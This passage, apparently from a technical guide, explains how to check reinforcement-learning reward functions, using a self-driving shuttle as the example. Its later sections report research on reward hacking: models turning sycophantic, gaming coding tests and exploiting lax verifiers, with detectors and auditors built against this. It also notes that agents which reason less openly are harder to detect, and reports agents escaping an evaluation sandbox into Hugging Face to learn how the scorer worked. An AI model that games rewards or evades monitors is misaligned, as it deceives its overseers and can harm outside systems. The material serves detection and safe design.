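P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X counts the pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y counts those tied only in the person's. Without ties, the TAC is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite orders.

Suppose a passenger ranks four options for the shuttle from best to worst: arriving, staying parked, a gamble with a 5% chance of a collision, and a certain collision. The gamble has an expected return of 0.95 × 8 − 0.05 × 101 = 2.55, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked. The other five of the six pairs match the passenger's order, so the TAC is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

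If the gamble had a 10% chance of a collision, its expected return would be −2.9, below that of staying parked. All six pairs would then agree and the TAC would be 1, although the reward function is the same. An operator that reports a high TAC therefore also needs to report which options people ranked. The formula also counts every pair equally, so a TAC of 0.67 doesn't show that the pair in the wrong order is the one that determines how often the shuttle crashes.

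The paper recommends ranking trajectories that differ clearly in behaviour. In the food-and-water world that Booth and colleagues used, scores from 12 trajectories correlated highly with scores from 1,200. The researchers got their trajectories from partly trained agents, but recordings of people doing the task would also work and would allow the check before any training.

The trajectories in each pair should also start from the same situation. If they do, potential-based shaping can't affect the TAC, because it adds the same amount to both. Suppose a pair instead contains the shuttle's usual 10 km trip, which scores 8, and a 2 km trip that takes 4 minutes and scores 9.6. With the earlier potential of −0.5 for each kilometre to go, shaping adds 5 to the usual trip and 1 to the 2 km trip. Their scores become 13 and 10.6, so their order reverses even though the shaping doesn't change which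 behaviour is best.

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* also reports a study with 11 people experienced in reinforcement learning. They saw an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories from the food-and-water world and repeatedly chose between two reward functions. Sometimes they saw only the functions, sometimes also the TAC of each, and sometimes a plot of the two rankings as well.

| | Reward functions only | With TAC | With TAC and plot |
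|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the function that trained better agents | 65% | 93% | 95% |
| Workload, on a scale from 1 to 7 | 3.19 | 1.96 | 1.83 |
| Average time | 661 seconds | 334 seconds | 393 seconds |

The paper reports a 41% higher success rate and a 1.5-fold reduction in workload with TAC, and 82% of participants found the versions with TAC the most useful. The differences in time weren't statistically significant, and they leave out the time an expert would need to rank the trajectories. This study had no human expert, so the researchers based the ranking on the time each agent spent fed, which was also their measure of a good reward function. A real stakeholder's ranking would be noisier, so the benefit might be smaller.

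Choosing between two finished reward functions is also easier than writing one. In the Lunar Lander study from *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, the 11 participants had to set all eight weights themselves. This time one of the paper's authors judged 148 pairs of video clips, and participants watched 15 of them. All participants could see the return their weights gave each trajectory, and six also saw the TAC after every change.

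Agents trained on the final weights landed on the pad in 63% of runs for the group with TAC and 20% for the group without it. The workload was 30% lower with TAC. The difference in landings was statistically significant, but the groups were tiny. The group without TAC had five people, and its 20% average had a standard error of 20 percentage points. That is possible only if one person's weights led to a landing in almost every run and the other four people's almost never did.

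TAC saved little of the labour. Participants adjusted their weights 44 times on average with it and 50 times without it. The researchers therefore also let a program find the weights, using a smooth version of the score called Soft-TAC:

Soft-TAC = average of y × tanh(α(G₁ − G₂))

G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the two trajectories, y is 1 if the person preferred the first and −1 if they preferred the second, and α controls how sharply the score responds to the gap between the returns. Because the tanh function levels off at 1 and −1, changing the weights slightly barely affects the score for an answer they currently get badly wrong, so that answer has little influence on the weights the program finds. The weights it found for Lunar Lander led to landings in 70% of runs, compared with 50% for the usual method based on the Bradley–Terry formula. That difference wasn't statistically significant,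 and the game's own reward function led to landings in 100% of runs.

A test in the racing game *Gran Turismo 7* is more worrying for anyone justifying learned weights. From the same 1,429 comparisons of lap times, with all other weights fixed, the usual method gave progress along the track a weight of 0.5 and Soft-TAC gave it 7. Cars trained with Soft-TAC were about seven seconds a lap faster, so its weight suited the goal better. But an operator can't defend a learned weight by citing people's choices alone if the fitting method can change it by a factor of 14. Ignoring answers that don't fit is also risky when they come from people, because an odd answer may reflect a concern that the reward leaves out rather than a slip.

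### Measuring the distance between two rewards

A designer or auditor may want to check whether a reward function matches a reference one. For example, an auditor might compare the reward in the code with the documented one after engineers have added training hints. Subtracting one reward from the other would be misleading, because rescaling and potential-based shaping change the numbers but not the best policy.

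Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) that removes these differences before comparing two reward functions. They were dissatisfied with judging a reward function by the policy trained on it. Suppose passengers prefer the hospital's main entrance to the side entrance, and the side entrance to the car park. If a reward function puts the car park second instead, a shuttle trained on it still goes to the main entrance, so the mistake stays hidden until that entrance closes.

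EPIC starts by converting each reward function R into a standard form:

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here the shuttle takes action a in state s and reaches state s′. The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random, and the average is over those draws. The added terms estimate and cancel the part of the reward that comes from the potential of the two states.

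A tiny example shows the cancelling. Suppose there are only two places, the depot with a potential of 0 and the hospital with a potential of 10, and the discount factor is 0.5 to keep the sums short. A reward made up entirely of shaping gives γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for each move:

| Move | Shaping reward | Standard form |
|---|---|---|
| Depot to depot | 0 | 0 |
| Depot to hospital | 5 | 0 |
| Hospital to depot | −10 | 0 |
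| Hospital to hospital | −5 | 0 |

The average reward is 2.5 for moves from the depot, −7.5 for moves from the hospital and −2.5 overall. For the move from the depot to the hospital, the standard form is therefore 5 + 0.5 × (−7.5) − 2.5 − 0.5 × (−2.5) = 0. The result is 0 because this reward consisted only of hints, which the standard form removes.

EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a sample of possible steps and turns it into a distance:

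distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

Correlation ignores scale, so doubling every reward doesn't change the distance. The distance is 0 if the two rewards differ only by scale and shaping, about 0.71 if they are uncorrelated, and 1 if one is the reverse of the other. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains that a measure of this kind is a pseudometric, which means that two different reward functions can have a distance of 0.

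EPIC's random draws include impossible steps, such as jumping from the depot to the hospital in one second. Gleave and colleagues included them because a step that is impossible in training may become possible after deployment. But *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that a learned reward model was not trained on such steps, so its scores for them are unreliable and can distort the distance.

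*STARC* (2023), which sets out a general framework for distances of this kind, raises a more basic objection by proving that no "EPIC-like" metric is sound. Roughly, this means that a small distance under such a metric doesn't guarantee that a policy trained on one reward will do acceptably well on the other, because EPIC leaves in some differences that have no effect on behaviour. For example, a reward function might add 1,000 when the shuttle meets a green light and subtract 1,000 when it meets a red one, with each equally likely whatever the shuttle does. This term averages zero, so it can't affect any decision. But if the same term is added to both the shuttle's reward and the exact opposite of that reward, which favours crashing, it dominates the correlation between them and the EPIC distance is close to zero. A sound distance also has to remove terms like this one, which requires knowing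 how likely each next state is.

EPIC does come with a guarantee, but a weak one. Gleave and colleagues prove that if a policy is the best one for reward B, its loss when judged by reward A is at most

16 × K × (size of A's rewards) × (EPIC distance) / (1 − γ)

K measures how well the sample of steps covers what the trained policies do. If a policy takes some step 50 times as often as that step appears in the sample, K is at least 50. The guarantee still holds for the traffic lights, but they make A's rewards so large that the limit on the loss is too high to be useful.

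A reward model that is almost always right can still produce a terrible policy when K is large. Suppose a reward model for the shuttle is correct everywhere except in a car wash, where it gives 1 point a minute instead of taking away 0.1. If one minute in 10,000 of the data comes from the car wash, the average error is only 0.00011 points a minute. But a policy trained on this model will drive to the car wash and stay there. It will spend nearly all its time in a place that made up a ten-thousandth of the data, so K is about 10,000. With a discount factor of 0.99, the guarantee then allows a loss of up to 16 million times the EPIC distance, multiplied by the size of the rewards.

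A low average error on collected data is therefore poor evidence that a learned reward is safe to optimise, because training pushes the policy towards whatever the reward model overrates. More data of the same kind helps little if it rarely includes the car wash. The designer has to look for cases where the model gives surprisingly high scores, and some of them may appear only in a trial run.

### Proving properties with a model checker

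All these scores and distances depend on a sample. A program called a model checker instead searches every state that a model of the system can reach, and reports whether a stated property ever fails. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (Gu, 2024) uses a model checker called UPPAAL to test reward functions before training.

To make this possible, Gu writes the reward as an automaton, a small set of situations with rules for moving between them. His example keeps separate running scores for safety, progress and comfort. In normal driving, all three rise steadily. If the car gets too close to an obstacle, the automaton moves to an unsafe situation, where the safety score falls and the other two stop rising. In another situation, the progress score falls because the car is moving away from its goal, and in a fourth, the comfort score falls because the car is turning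 or accelerating too hard.

The model checker can then test whether the automaton always enters the right situation. It can also test whether the weighted total of the three scores ever rises above zero in the unsafe situation, which would mean that progress or comfort had outweighed danger. When a test fails, the program produces a counterexample for the designer to study. Through these tests, Gu found that some of his weights let progress outweigh unsafe driving, and he used the results to choose new ones. The tests took less than 20 seconds.

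The automaton is similar to a reward machine, which divides a task into stages, each with its own rewards. Abouelazm and colleagues suggest reward machines for driving, with different stages for different manoeuvres or road conditions. A reward machine would also suit the residents who accept one shortcut per trip but not two. It would need only two stages, "no shortcut yet" and "one shortcut taken", with a penalty for any shortcut in the second, and a resident could read and check that rule.

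A driving strategy proved safe in a model may not be safe on the road. When Gu made the model's sensor readings less precise and less frequent, the program still produced strategies that it had proved safe, but in simulation some of them came closer to an obstacle than the safety threshold allowed. The experiments also covered only one left turn at one simulated junction, and the time an exhaustive search takes can grow exponentially with the length of the driving task.

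The designer also has to choose the right property to check. In Gu's example, a collision divides the safety score by a large number such as 100. This lowers a positive score but raises a score of −50 to −0.5, so a car with a negative score would gain by crashing. Comparing a near miss with a crash, as in the check on preference order, would reveal the problem.

The shuttle's reward would pass a test of whether other rewards can ever make up for a collision, because a trip earns at most 10 and the penalty for a collision is 100. But the shuttle would set off even with a one-in-14 chance of crashing. The test evaluates each trajectory separately, so it can't show how often crashes would happen under the reward function.

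## Testing what training does with the reward

Checks that need no training cover only the trajectories that somebody wrote down or that a model of the system contains. During training, the agent tries millions of others and learns to repeat those that score highest, so it tends to find trajectories that the reward function scores too high.

### Why some faults appear only under optimisation

The shuttle's reward model that is wrong only in the car wash is an example of this. If a learner explores at random and spends one minute in 10,000 there, the same share as in the collected data, it has about a 10% chance of reaching the car wash in 1,000 minutes of practice and a 99.995% chance in 100,000 minutes. Once there, it stays, because it earns 1 point a minute in the car wash and only about 0.4 in ordinary driving (10 points every 20 minutes, minus 0.1 a minute). A team that stopped training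 after 1,000 minutes would probably see the shuttle drive normally.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave a formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*. They compare the written reward, often called the proxy, with a true reward that represents what people want. The written reward is hackable if there are two policies, π₁ and π₂, for which

J_written(π₂) > J_written(π₁) and J_true(π₂) < J_true(π₁)

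J is the expected return. The bonus of 0.5 per kilometre driven makes the shuttle's reward hackable in this sense, because changing from a direct trip to 50 km of circling raises the written return from 13 to 28 and lowers the original return from 8 to −2.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if policies can act partly at random, two reward functions that rank policies differently are always hackable, unless one of them gives every policy the same score. Almost any handwritten reward function will therefore be hackable. But this means only that there is some pair of policies that the two functions rank in opposite order. A designer has to train a learner to find out whether it will move from the better policy to the worse one.

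### Stronger learners and sudden shifts

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built four environments (traffic control, pandemic lockdowns, insulin dosing and an Atari game) and gave each one written rewards that differed from the true reward. In one version of the pandemic task, for example, the written reward left out the political damage caused by a lockdown. They then made the agents more or less capable by changing network size, length of training, the precision of actions and the accuracy of observations.

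More capable agents often earned a higher written reward and a lower true reward than less capable ones, and the change was sometimes abrupt. In one traffic task, the written reward measured average speed and the true reward measured average commuting time. Smaller networks let a car merge onto a highway, but larger ones stopped it on the ramp. This raised the average speed, because merging would have slowed the many cars already on the highway, but it made the stopped car's commute much longer. Tests of only the smaller networks would not have revealed the problem with the reward.

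Work from 2026 has found the same divergence in language models, though its pattern varies. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared the written reward with true performance on three tasks. When the reward favoured flattery, the two rose together for much of training before separating. When it favoured long answers, true performance peaked early and then declined. In coding, true performance fell abruptly to below its level before training. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) mentions a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

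Faults can also spread to behaviour that the reward doesn't cover. Beigi and colleagues trained a model to exploit a reward for code, and its sycophancy rate (how often it told users what they wanted to hear) rose from 36.2% to 58.7%, although the training didn't reward agreement. A test that tracks only the behaviour the designer is worried about could miss this kind of spread.

### How to run a trial

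The designer should keep the reward fixed and train several policies on it in simulation, varying the network size, training length and algorithm. The strongest setting should be at least as strong as the one the operator plans to use.

It also helps to use the same reward to score some trips driven by a careful human. If a policy drives badly and scores lower than the human, the learning algorithm may have failed, but if such a policy scores higher, the reward is at fault.

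Next, the designer needs measurements of outcomes that the reward leaves out. The shuttle's reward ignores close passes to cyclists, so the simulator should count them. In this invented trial, no trip ends in a collision:

| Training steps | Average return | Trip time | Passes within a metre of a cyclist, per 100 trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 7.6 | 24 minutes | 3 |
| 2 million | 7.9 | 21 minutes | 4 |
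| 4 million | 8.0 | 20 minutes | 4 |
| 8 million | 8.2 | 18 minutes | 31 |

The return rises smoothly even though the shuttle began to squeeze past cyclists somewhere between 4 and 8 million steps (last column). A team that saved only the final policy would see the 31 close passes, but couldn't tell that the behaviour was new or when it started. If the team had saved checkpoints (copies of the policy at regular intervals), it could test earlier policies to find out.

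This works only for outcomes that someone thought to measure. To find the others, people have to watch or read the highest-scoring runs, because exploiting a fault in the reward raises a run's score. Comparing these runs with high-scoring ones from earlier checkpoints makes new behavior easier to notice.

A detector small enough to train on a laptop can help decide which runs to read first. Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, trained such a network to recognise reward hacking in records of AI agents at work. It caught 83% of the hacks while wrongly flagging 5% of the honest runs. But it relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning. Given a random hacked run and a random honest run, the network scored the hacked one higher about 95% of the time, and only 62% when the reasoning was removed. A version trained without the reasoning reached 76%. An agent that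 explained itself less openly would therefore be harder to catch.

The last part of the trial is to change the environment. A reward that works on dry roads with light traffic may fail in rain or on a narrow street. There are too many combinations of conditions to try them all.

### Choosing the environments most likely to expose a fault

In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021), the designer writes a reward that works in a few environments, and a program proposes another environment where that reward might fail. The designer looks at the resulting behaviour, revises the reward, and repeats the process.

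The method builds on an earlier idea called inverse reward design, which treats the written reward only as evidence of what the designer wants. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, explain it with a self-driving car whose reward was designed in clear weather. The designer may not have specified that the car should slow down on a wet road. We can infer little about the designer's wishes from that omission, because the rule would have made no difference in clear weather.

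The idea has a simple formula. In a given environment, the probability that a designer writes the reward w is proportional to

exp(β × true return of the behaviour that w produces)

A larger β means the designer makes fewer mistakes. Suppose two accounts of what people want from the shuttle are equally likely at first. In one, close passes don't matter, and in the other, each one subtracts 5 points. On an empty road, a reward with a penalty for close passes produces the same driving as one without it, so we can't learn which account is right from the designer's choice.

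Now put the shuttle behind a cyclist on a narrow street, where it can squeeze past or wait a minute at a cost of 0.1. Assume the designer either adds a penalty large enough to make it wait or leaves the reward alone. With β = 1, the formula gives:

| What people want | Designer adds the penalty | Designer leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Close passes don't matter | 47.5% | 52.5% |
| Each close pass costs 5 points | 99.3% | 0.7% |

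The probability that close passes matter rises from 50% to 68% if the designer adds the penalty, and falls to 1% if the designer leaves it out. The narrow street is therefore a useful test whichever way the designer responds, while the empty road is useless. The program by He and Dragan estimates how much each candidate environment would reduce uncertainty about the true reward, and proposes the one that would reduce it most.

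They tested the method with simulated designers and with 14 robotics experts, on a task in which a car changes lanes among obstacles and other cars. The other cars drove at constant speed, so the task was much simpler than driving on a real street. They report that the method found harder test scenarios and improved the car's behaviour in new environments more quickly. It works best when its collection of environments covers everything the car will meet after deployment. If no environment in the collection contains a cyclist, the program can't propose a scenario with one.

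Ratner and colleagues use the same idea to make the designer's job easier. The designer writes a separate reward for each environment, and a program infers a common reward that would explain all of them. In two user studies, one with 30 people recruited online and the other with a simulated robot arm, this method took 51% less time on average than writing a single reward for all the environments. In new environments, the gap between the return achieved and the best possible return was also 70% smaller. However, the researchers showed the online participants the behaviour to aim for, so that study didn't test whether the method helps people who are still deciding what they want.

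### Planning for a reward that is wrong somewhere

Designers may miss an environment no matter how many they try, so some researchers assume that the written reward is wrong somewhere and try to limit the damage. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) builds on a definition of reward hacking by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2025). The definition starts from a reference policy, such as the one the operator already uses. The written reward is a correlated proxy if its correlation r with the true reward is positive over the steps that the reference policy takes. Reward hacking occurs when training on this proxy produces a policy with a lower true return than the reference policy.

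This definition is narrower than Skalse and colleagues', which covers any two policies. Under it, a new shuttle policy that improves on the old one but falls short of the ideal doesn't count as reward hacking. The comparison with the old policy is probably more useful to an operator deciding whether to replace a working system.

A reward model's high correlation with the true reward does little to prevent training from producing a bad policy. If the reference policy makes 20-minute trips and spends one minute in 10,000 in the car wash, the faulty reward model's correlation with the true reward is about 0.99999, but training can produce a policy that ends up in the car wash.

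Laidlaw and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for departing from the reference policy, and the penalty is larger when r is lower. Liu and colleagues instead consider every possible true reward that has the assumed correlation with the written one, and train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. The worst case has an exact formula. Compared with the reference policy, the new policy's true reward changes by at least

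r × P − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²)

P is the new policy's average written reward minus the reference policy's, measured in standard deviations. χ² measures how differently the two policies spend their time. For a shuttle that never leaves the car wash, χ² is 10,000 − 1 = 9,999.

In this example, P is 0.275 and √(1 − r²) is about 0.00505. The formula gives 0.275 − 0.505 = −0.23, so the policy could be worse than the reference by 0.23 standard deviations. The actual loss is the same, since the shuttle loses 0.1 points a minute instead of earning an average of 0.4. The car wash looks better on the written reward alone, but it fails under the formula.

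Liu and colleagues tested the method on simulated traffic, pandemic, insulin and tomato-watering tasks and on a language model, training five policies for each task. Their policies had better worst-case returns than those trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method, and competitive true returns. When the reward is a weighted sum, a second version of the method also gives the worst-case weights, so a designer can see which outcomes a policy is most vulnerable on. That version lost some of its advantage when the researchers judged it on outcomes missing during training.

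I would be cautious about these results, because the main measure of success is also what the method optimises. Liu and colleagues left out runs that entered situations the reference policy never visits, where reward hacking is most likely and the guarantee doesn't apply, though they reported separately how often this happened. Nobody knows r in practice, so they tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case return. The chosen r ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin. If r were 0.9 in the car wash example, the formula would give −43 instead of −0.23, so a modest error in r could make a policy far too cautious or far too risky.

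### Detecting reward hacking in language models

A simulator can count close passes, but there is no comparable count for good medical advice. A language model that marks answers against a rubric may also give higher marks for features that nobody intended to reward.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) created such preferences on purpose. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, to follow instructions or answer health questions. One marking model scored each answer against the rubric, and another added 0.5 if the answer had a particular irrelevant feature, such as certain words or self-praise. Training used the total score, but the researchers recorded the two parts separately so they could see when the model began to optimize for the bonus.

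It did so in six of the eight combinations of task and feature. The onset, defined as the step at which the gap between the two scores had grown and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers, ranged from step 68 to step 478. Features that tended to appear in good answers early in training took over fastest. Answer quality also fell. On a health benchmark, the model scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a bonus, but 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise.

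The researchers then tested whether a detector could find the onset without seeing the separate scores. Their detector is a language-model agent that reads the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores. It compares early and late answers, forms a hypothesis about what changed, measures the change, and narrows down when it began. They compared this detector with a simpler monitor that judges each step separately.

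| Task and rewarded feature | Onset, with range of estimates | Agent's estimate | Simple monitor's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 332 |
| Instructions, certain words | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 169 |
| Instructions, format | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 283 |
| Health, certain words | 91 (91–95) | 86 | Missed |
| Health, tone | 68 (68–79) | 75 | Missed |
| Health, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | Missed |

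Giving the simple monitor the total scores didn't help, and it still missed three runs. This supports comparing checkpoints instead of judging each one separately. But every run had just one planted fault, and real marking models probably have several that overlap.

Beigi and colleagues look for reward hacking inside the reward model. They train a language model to get high scores by exploiting the reward model's mistakes, and they train a classifier, called the auditor, to recognise the exploits. The auditor uses the reward model's internal activations, the numbers the reward model computes while scoring a response. As the language model learns to avoid detection, the auditor keeps learning from its new attempts.

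The researchers tested the auditor on 500 good answers and 500 exploits, all high-scoring. The reward model's average scores were almost the same for both groups, 0.91 for the good answers and 0.89 for the exploits. The auditor estimated the probability that each answer was genuine, and its estimates averaged 0.89 for the good answers and 0.21 for the exploits. GPT-4, which was given only the text, averaged 0.78 and 0.34.

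During ordinary training, the auditor's estimate then reduces the reward for suspicious answers:

adjusted reward = reward × (auditor's estimate)^γ

Here γ is not a discount factor but a setting for how strict the adjustment is. With γ = 2, a good answer with the average scores above would keep about 0.72 points and an exploit about 0.04. These are the results for one of the three models they tested, Llama-3.1-8B:

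| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary training | With the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rate | 34.1% | 67.6% | 36.4% |
| Helpfulness score | 44.8 | 79.2 | 78.6 |
| Average summary length, in tokens | 142 | 341 | 157 |
| Gamed the coding tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 18.4% |
| Solved the coding problem, on hidden tests | 31.6% | 37.1% | 38.4% |

The model kept nearly all the gains in helpfulness and lost most of the sycophancy, but it still gamed the coding tests almost five times as often as before training. The method needs access to the reward model's internals, which an outside auditor may not have. It can also miss faults that come from the preference data. If the people who made the choices preferred flattery, the auditor might well treat flattery as genuine quality.

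The third study, *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026), explains why a training log can look perfect while quality collapses. It considers automatic checkers that accept every correct answer but also some wrong ones, and give every accepted answer a reward of 1. The training log would look the same whether all the accepted answers were correct or some were wrong, so an alarm that relied on the log alone would go off equally often in both cases. Logging more detail doesn't help unless it adds new information about which answers are correct.

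Wang and colleagues' detector doesn't contradict this, because it uses a language model to process the answers, and that model has already learned something about good answers from outside the log.

Moya and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a small language model that had to replace digits according to rules. The checker looked at only part of each answer. After ordinary training, it accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to new test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers then audited accepted answers to see whether they were correct, and used the results to steer training away from the errors. When they audited every accepted answer, 97.2% of the final answers were correct, compared with 95.2% when they audited a random quarter.

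The experiment deliberately made the check easy to exploit. Each prompt included a wrong answer that would pass, and the model had already learned to give some wrong answers of that kind. By the end, errors were so common that auditing a single accepted answer would have had about a 98% chance of finding an error. Rarer errors need larger samples. If 5% of accepted answers are wrong, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one wrong answer. Detecting a problem may therefore take far fewer audits than correcting it did in this experiment.

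### The limits and risks of a trial

When a trial shows no reward hacking, that result applies only to the learning algorithm, settings and environments tested. Two of Wang and colleagues' eight runs showed no reward hacking, although the researchers had deliberately put a fault in both rewards. They suspect that the model needed more training to find the fault. An operator relying on only those two runs would have approved faulty rewards.

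Ruling out rare failures takes a lot of testing, even for a single policy in a single simulator. If n independent trips produce no collisions, the collision rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. An operator that wants evidence that the rate is at most one collision in 100,000 trips therefore needs about 300,000 trips without a collision, and has to start again if it retrains the policy.

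Testing can also cause harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated during a cybersecurity evaluation, but they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August 2026 that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. A trial of a reward function deliberately trains strong agents to find faults in a score, so before starting the strongest runs, the designer should check that the agents can't reach real systems.

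## Explaining a reward function to the people it affects

After a reward function passes the checks and the trial, the operator still has to explain it to passengers and residents, most of whom will never read the code. A resident may want to know what the function rewards in general, or why the shuttle sat at a junction this morning. These questions need different explanations, and either explanation can leave people feeling well informed but still unable to predict what the shuttle will do.

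### What each form shows and hides

Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, separate explanations that describe the outcomes and weights from explanations that show behaviour. This table applies both kinds to the shuttle and adds some newer forms:

| Form | Shuttle example | Shows | Hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of outcomes and weights | Arrival +10, each minute −0.1, collision −100 | The exchange rates, and which outcomes are missing | What the shuttle will do on a given street |
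| Example trajectories | Videos of typical trips | Behaviour | The reasons for it, and rare situations |
| Contrasting trajectories | Two ways through one junction, with the reward for each | Which differences affect the score | Differences that nobody compares |
| Simplified equivalent reward | 10 for arriving, minus 0.1 for each minute taken | The trade-offs without the training hints | How the hints affected learning |
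| Decision tree | "Did it hit anything? If so, −100" | The rule behind each score | How scores add up over a trip |
| Reward decomposition | The expected points from each outcome, for waiting and for going | Which outcome decides a choice | Whether the predictions are right |

A list of the reward function's terms and weights is the most direct explanation, and it lets a cyclist see at once that close passes are missing. But Sanneman and Shah point out that a long list is hard to keep in mind, and that people who understand every weight may still be unable to work out the resulting behaviour. Participants in Rani and colleagues' study could work out the behaviour, but only for simple tasks.

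The operator could shorten the list by showing only the largest weights, but the shuttle's list would then leave out time. Time has the smallest weight, yet it is the only outcome that differs between ordinary trips. The operator could also combine outcomes, such as listing hard stops and sharp turns together as "comfort", but this would hide how the reward function trades hard stops against sharp turns.

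Videos can explain a reward function without making people do arithmetic. Sanneman and Shah suggest showing the best and worst trajectories under the reward function, or a summary of the moments when a wrong action would lose the most reward. A summary for the shuttle would include busy junctions and skip the empty straight roads. But different reward functions can produce the same video, as collision penalties of 100 and 1,000 would on a dry road.

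### Splitting a decision into its outcomes

Many reinforcement learning systems estimate Q(s,a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy, and pick the action with the highest value. If a shuttle at a junction estimates a value of 8.58 for waiting and 7.9 for going, it waits, but a passenger who sees those two numbers still doesn't know why.

Reward decomposition keeps a separate estimate for each outcome. The reward is a sum, and the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so

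Q(s,a) = Q_arrival(s,a) + Q_time(s,a) + Q_collision(s,a)

Each term on the right is the total that one outcome is expected to contribute from now until the end of the trip. All the terms have to be based on the same future driving. If the time estimate were based on the shuttle driving fast and the collision estimate on it driving slowly, their sum would describe a trip that can't happen.

Suppose the shuttle expects another 12 minutes on the road and a 0.2% chance of a collision if it waits for a gap in the traffic. If it goes now, it expects 10 minutes and a 1% chance. With the shuttle's usual weights, the values are:

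| Outcome | Wait | Go | Wait minus go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 9.98 | 9.90 | +0.08 |
| Time | −1.20 | −1.00 | −0.20 |
| Collision risk | −0.20 | −1.00 | +0.80 |
| **Total** | **8.58** | **7.90** | **+0.68** |

Arrival has the largest values but hardly affects the choice, because those values are nearly the same for both actions. Collision risk determines the choice, since without that row going would score 8.90 and waiting 8.78. Removing either of the other rows would still leave waiting ahead.

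The operator can also work out how much a weight would have to change for the shuttle to act differently. Waiting lowers the chance of a collision by 0.8 percentage points, which outweighs the other two rows as long as the collision penalty is above 15. The shuttle would therefore wait at this junction with either the operator's penalty of 100 or the 1,000 that the resident wants. For the shuttle to go, as a passenger in a hurry might prefer, the penalty for each minute would have to be above 0.44, over four times the present weight.

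These figures can mislead in two ways. A value of −1.0 for collision risk could come from a 1% chance of a 100-point penalty or a 0.1% chance of a 1,000-point one, so the operator should give the chance and the penalty separately. The values are also only the system's predictions, which can be wrong. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) describes a game-playing agent that predicted large penalties for attacking its own side, although it never did so when it had another option. During training it had tried random actions, some of which hit friendly targets, and its predictions still reflected those accidents. A shuttle trained the same way could wait at junctions because its predictions still reflect mistakes it no longer makes. Anyone checking whether the 1% is right needs evidence from outside the reward function.

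Decomposition also needs a reward with separate, meaningful parts. A reward model learned from people's choices usually produces only a single score.

### Comparing trajectories that score differently

Contrasting trajectories can help explain even a reward model that nobody can read. In *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024) take a recorded trajectory and generate an alternative that branches off at a chosen point. The viewer sees both branches and the average reward per step for each. In their illustration, a car that drives straight gets 4 and one that swerves gets 2. The viewer might conclude that the reward function penalises swerving, or that it penalises getting close to the other lane, and would need another pair of trajectories to tell which.

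A program searches for useful pairs of trajectories by scoring each candidate pair on six criteria. It favours pairs that differ greatly in reward and are unlike those already shown, and whose trajectories are short and similar to each other. It also favours a branch that starts where the choice of action matters and that the system might plausibly follow.

Wehner and colleagues tested the method on one learned reward function, for an agent that rescues people from a simulated burning building. In place of a human viewer, they trained a neural network on 800 pairs, described by 46 measurements such as the average distance from an object, and then had it predict the rewards for new trajectories. It predicted better when trained on pairs from the careful search than on random pairs, but the correlation between its predictions and the true rewards never exceeded 0.60. No resident would sit through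 800 pairs, but people have common sense that the network lacked, so they might learn more from ten. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Evaluating the Objective and Subjective Impacts of xAI* (2022), a study of people working with software agents, offers some encouragement for this type of explanation. It reports benefits from counterfactual ("what if") explanations and shortcomings in confidence scores.

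Preferring pairs with large differences in reward helped the network most, but it could hide what a cyclist needs to know. Under the shuttle's reward function, passing a cyclist at 50 centimetres scores the same as passing at a metre and a half. That pair would immediately show that the function ignores how closely the shuttle passes, but a search for large differences will tend to skip it. Operators should therefore let people propose their own comparisons.

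Short branches also miss risks. The best search method produced branches that averaged fewer than three steps. If the shuttle makes one decision per second, three seconds of waiting and three seconds of going will nearly always get the same tiny time penalty, and the difference in collision risk won't appear.

### Rewriting the reward in a simpler form

*Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (Jenner and Gleave, 2022) uses potential-based shaping to make a reward easier to read. The paper's program searches for the shaping terms that make the reward as simple as possible, then displays the result. A reward counts as simple if most steps score close to zero, or if the score changes little from one step to the next.

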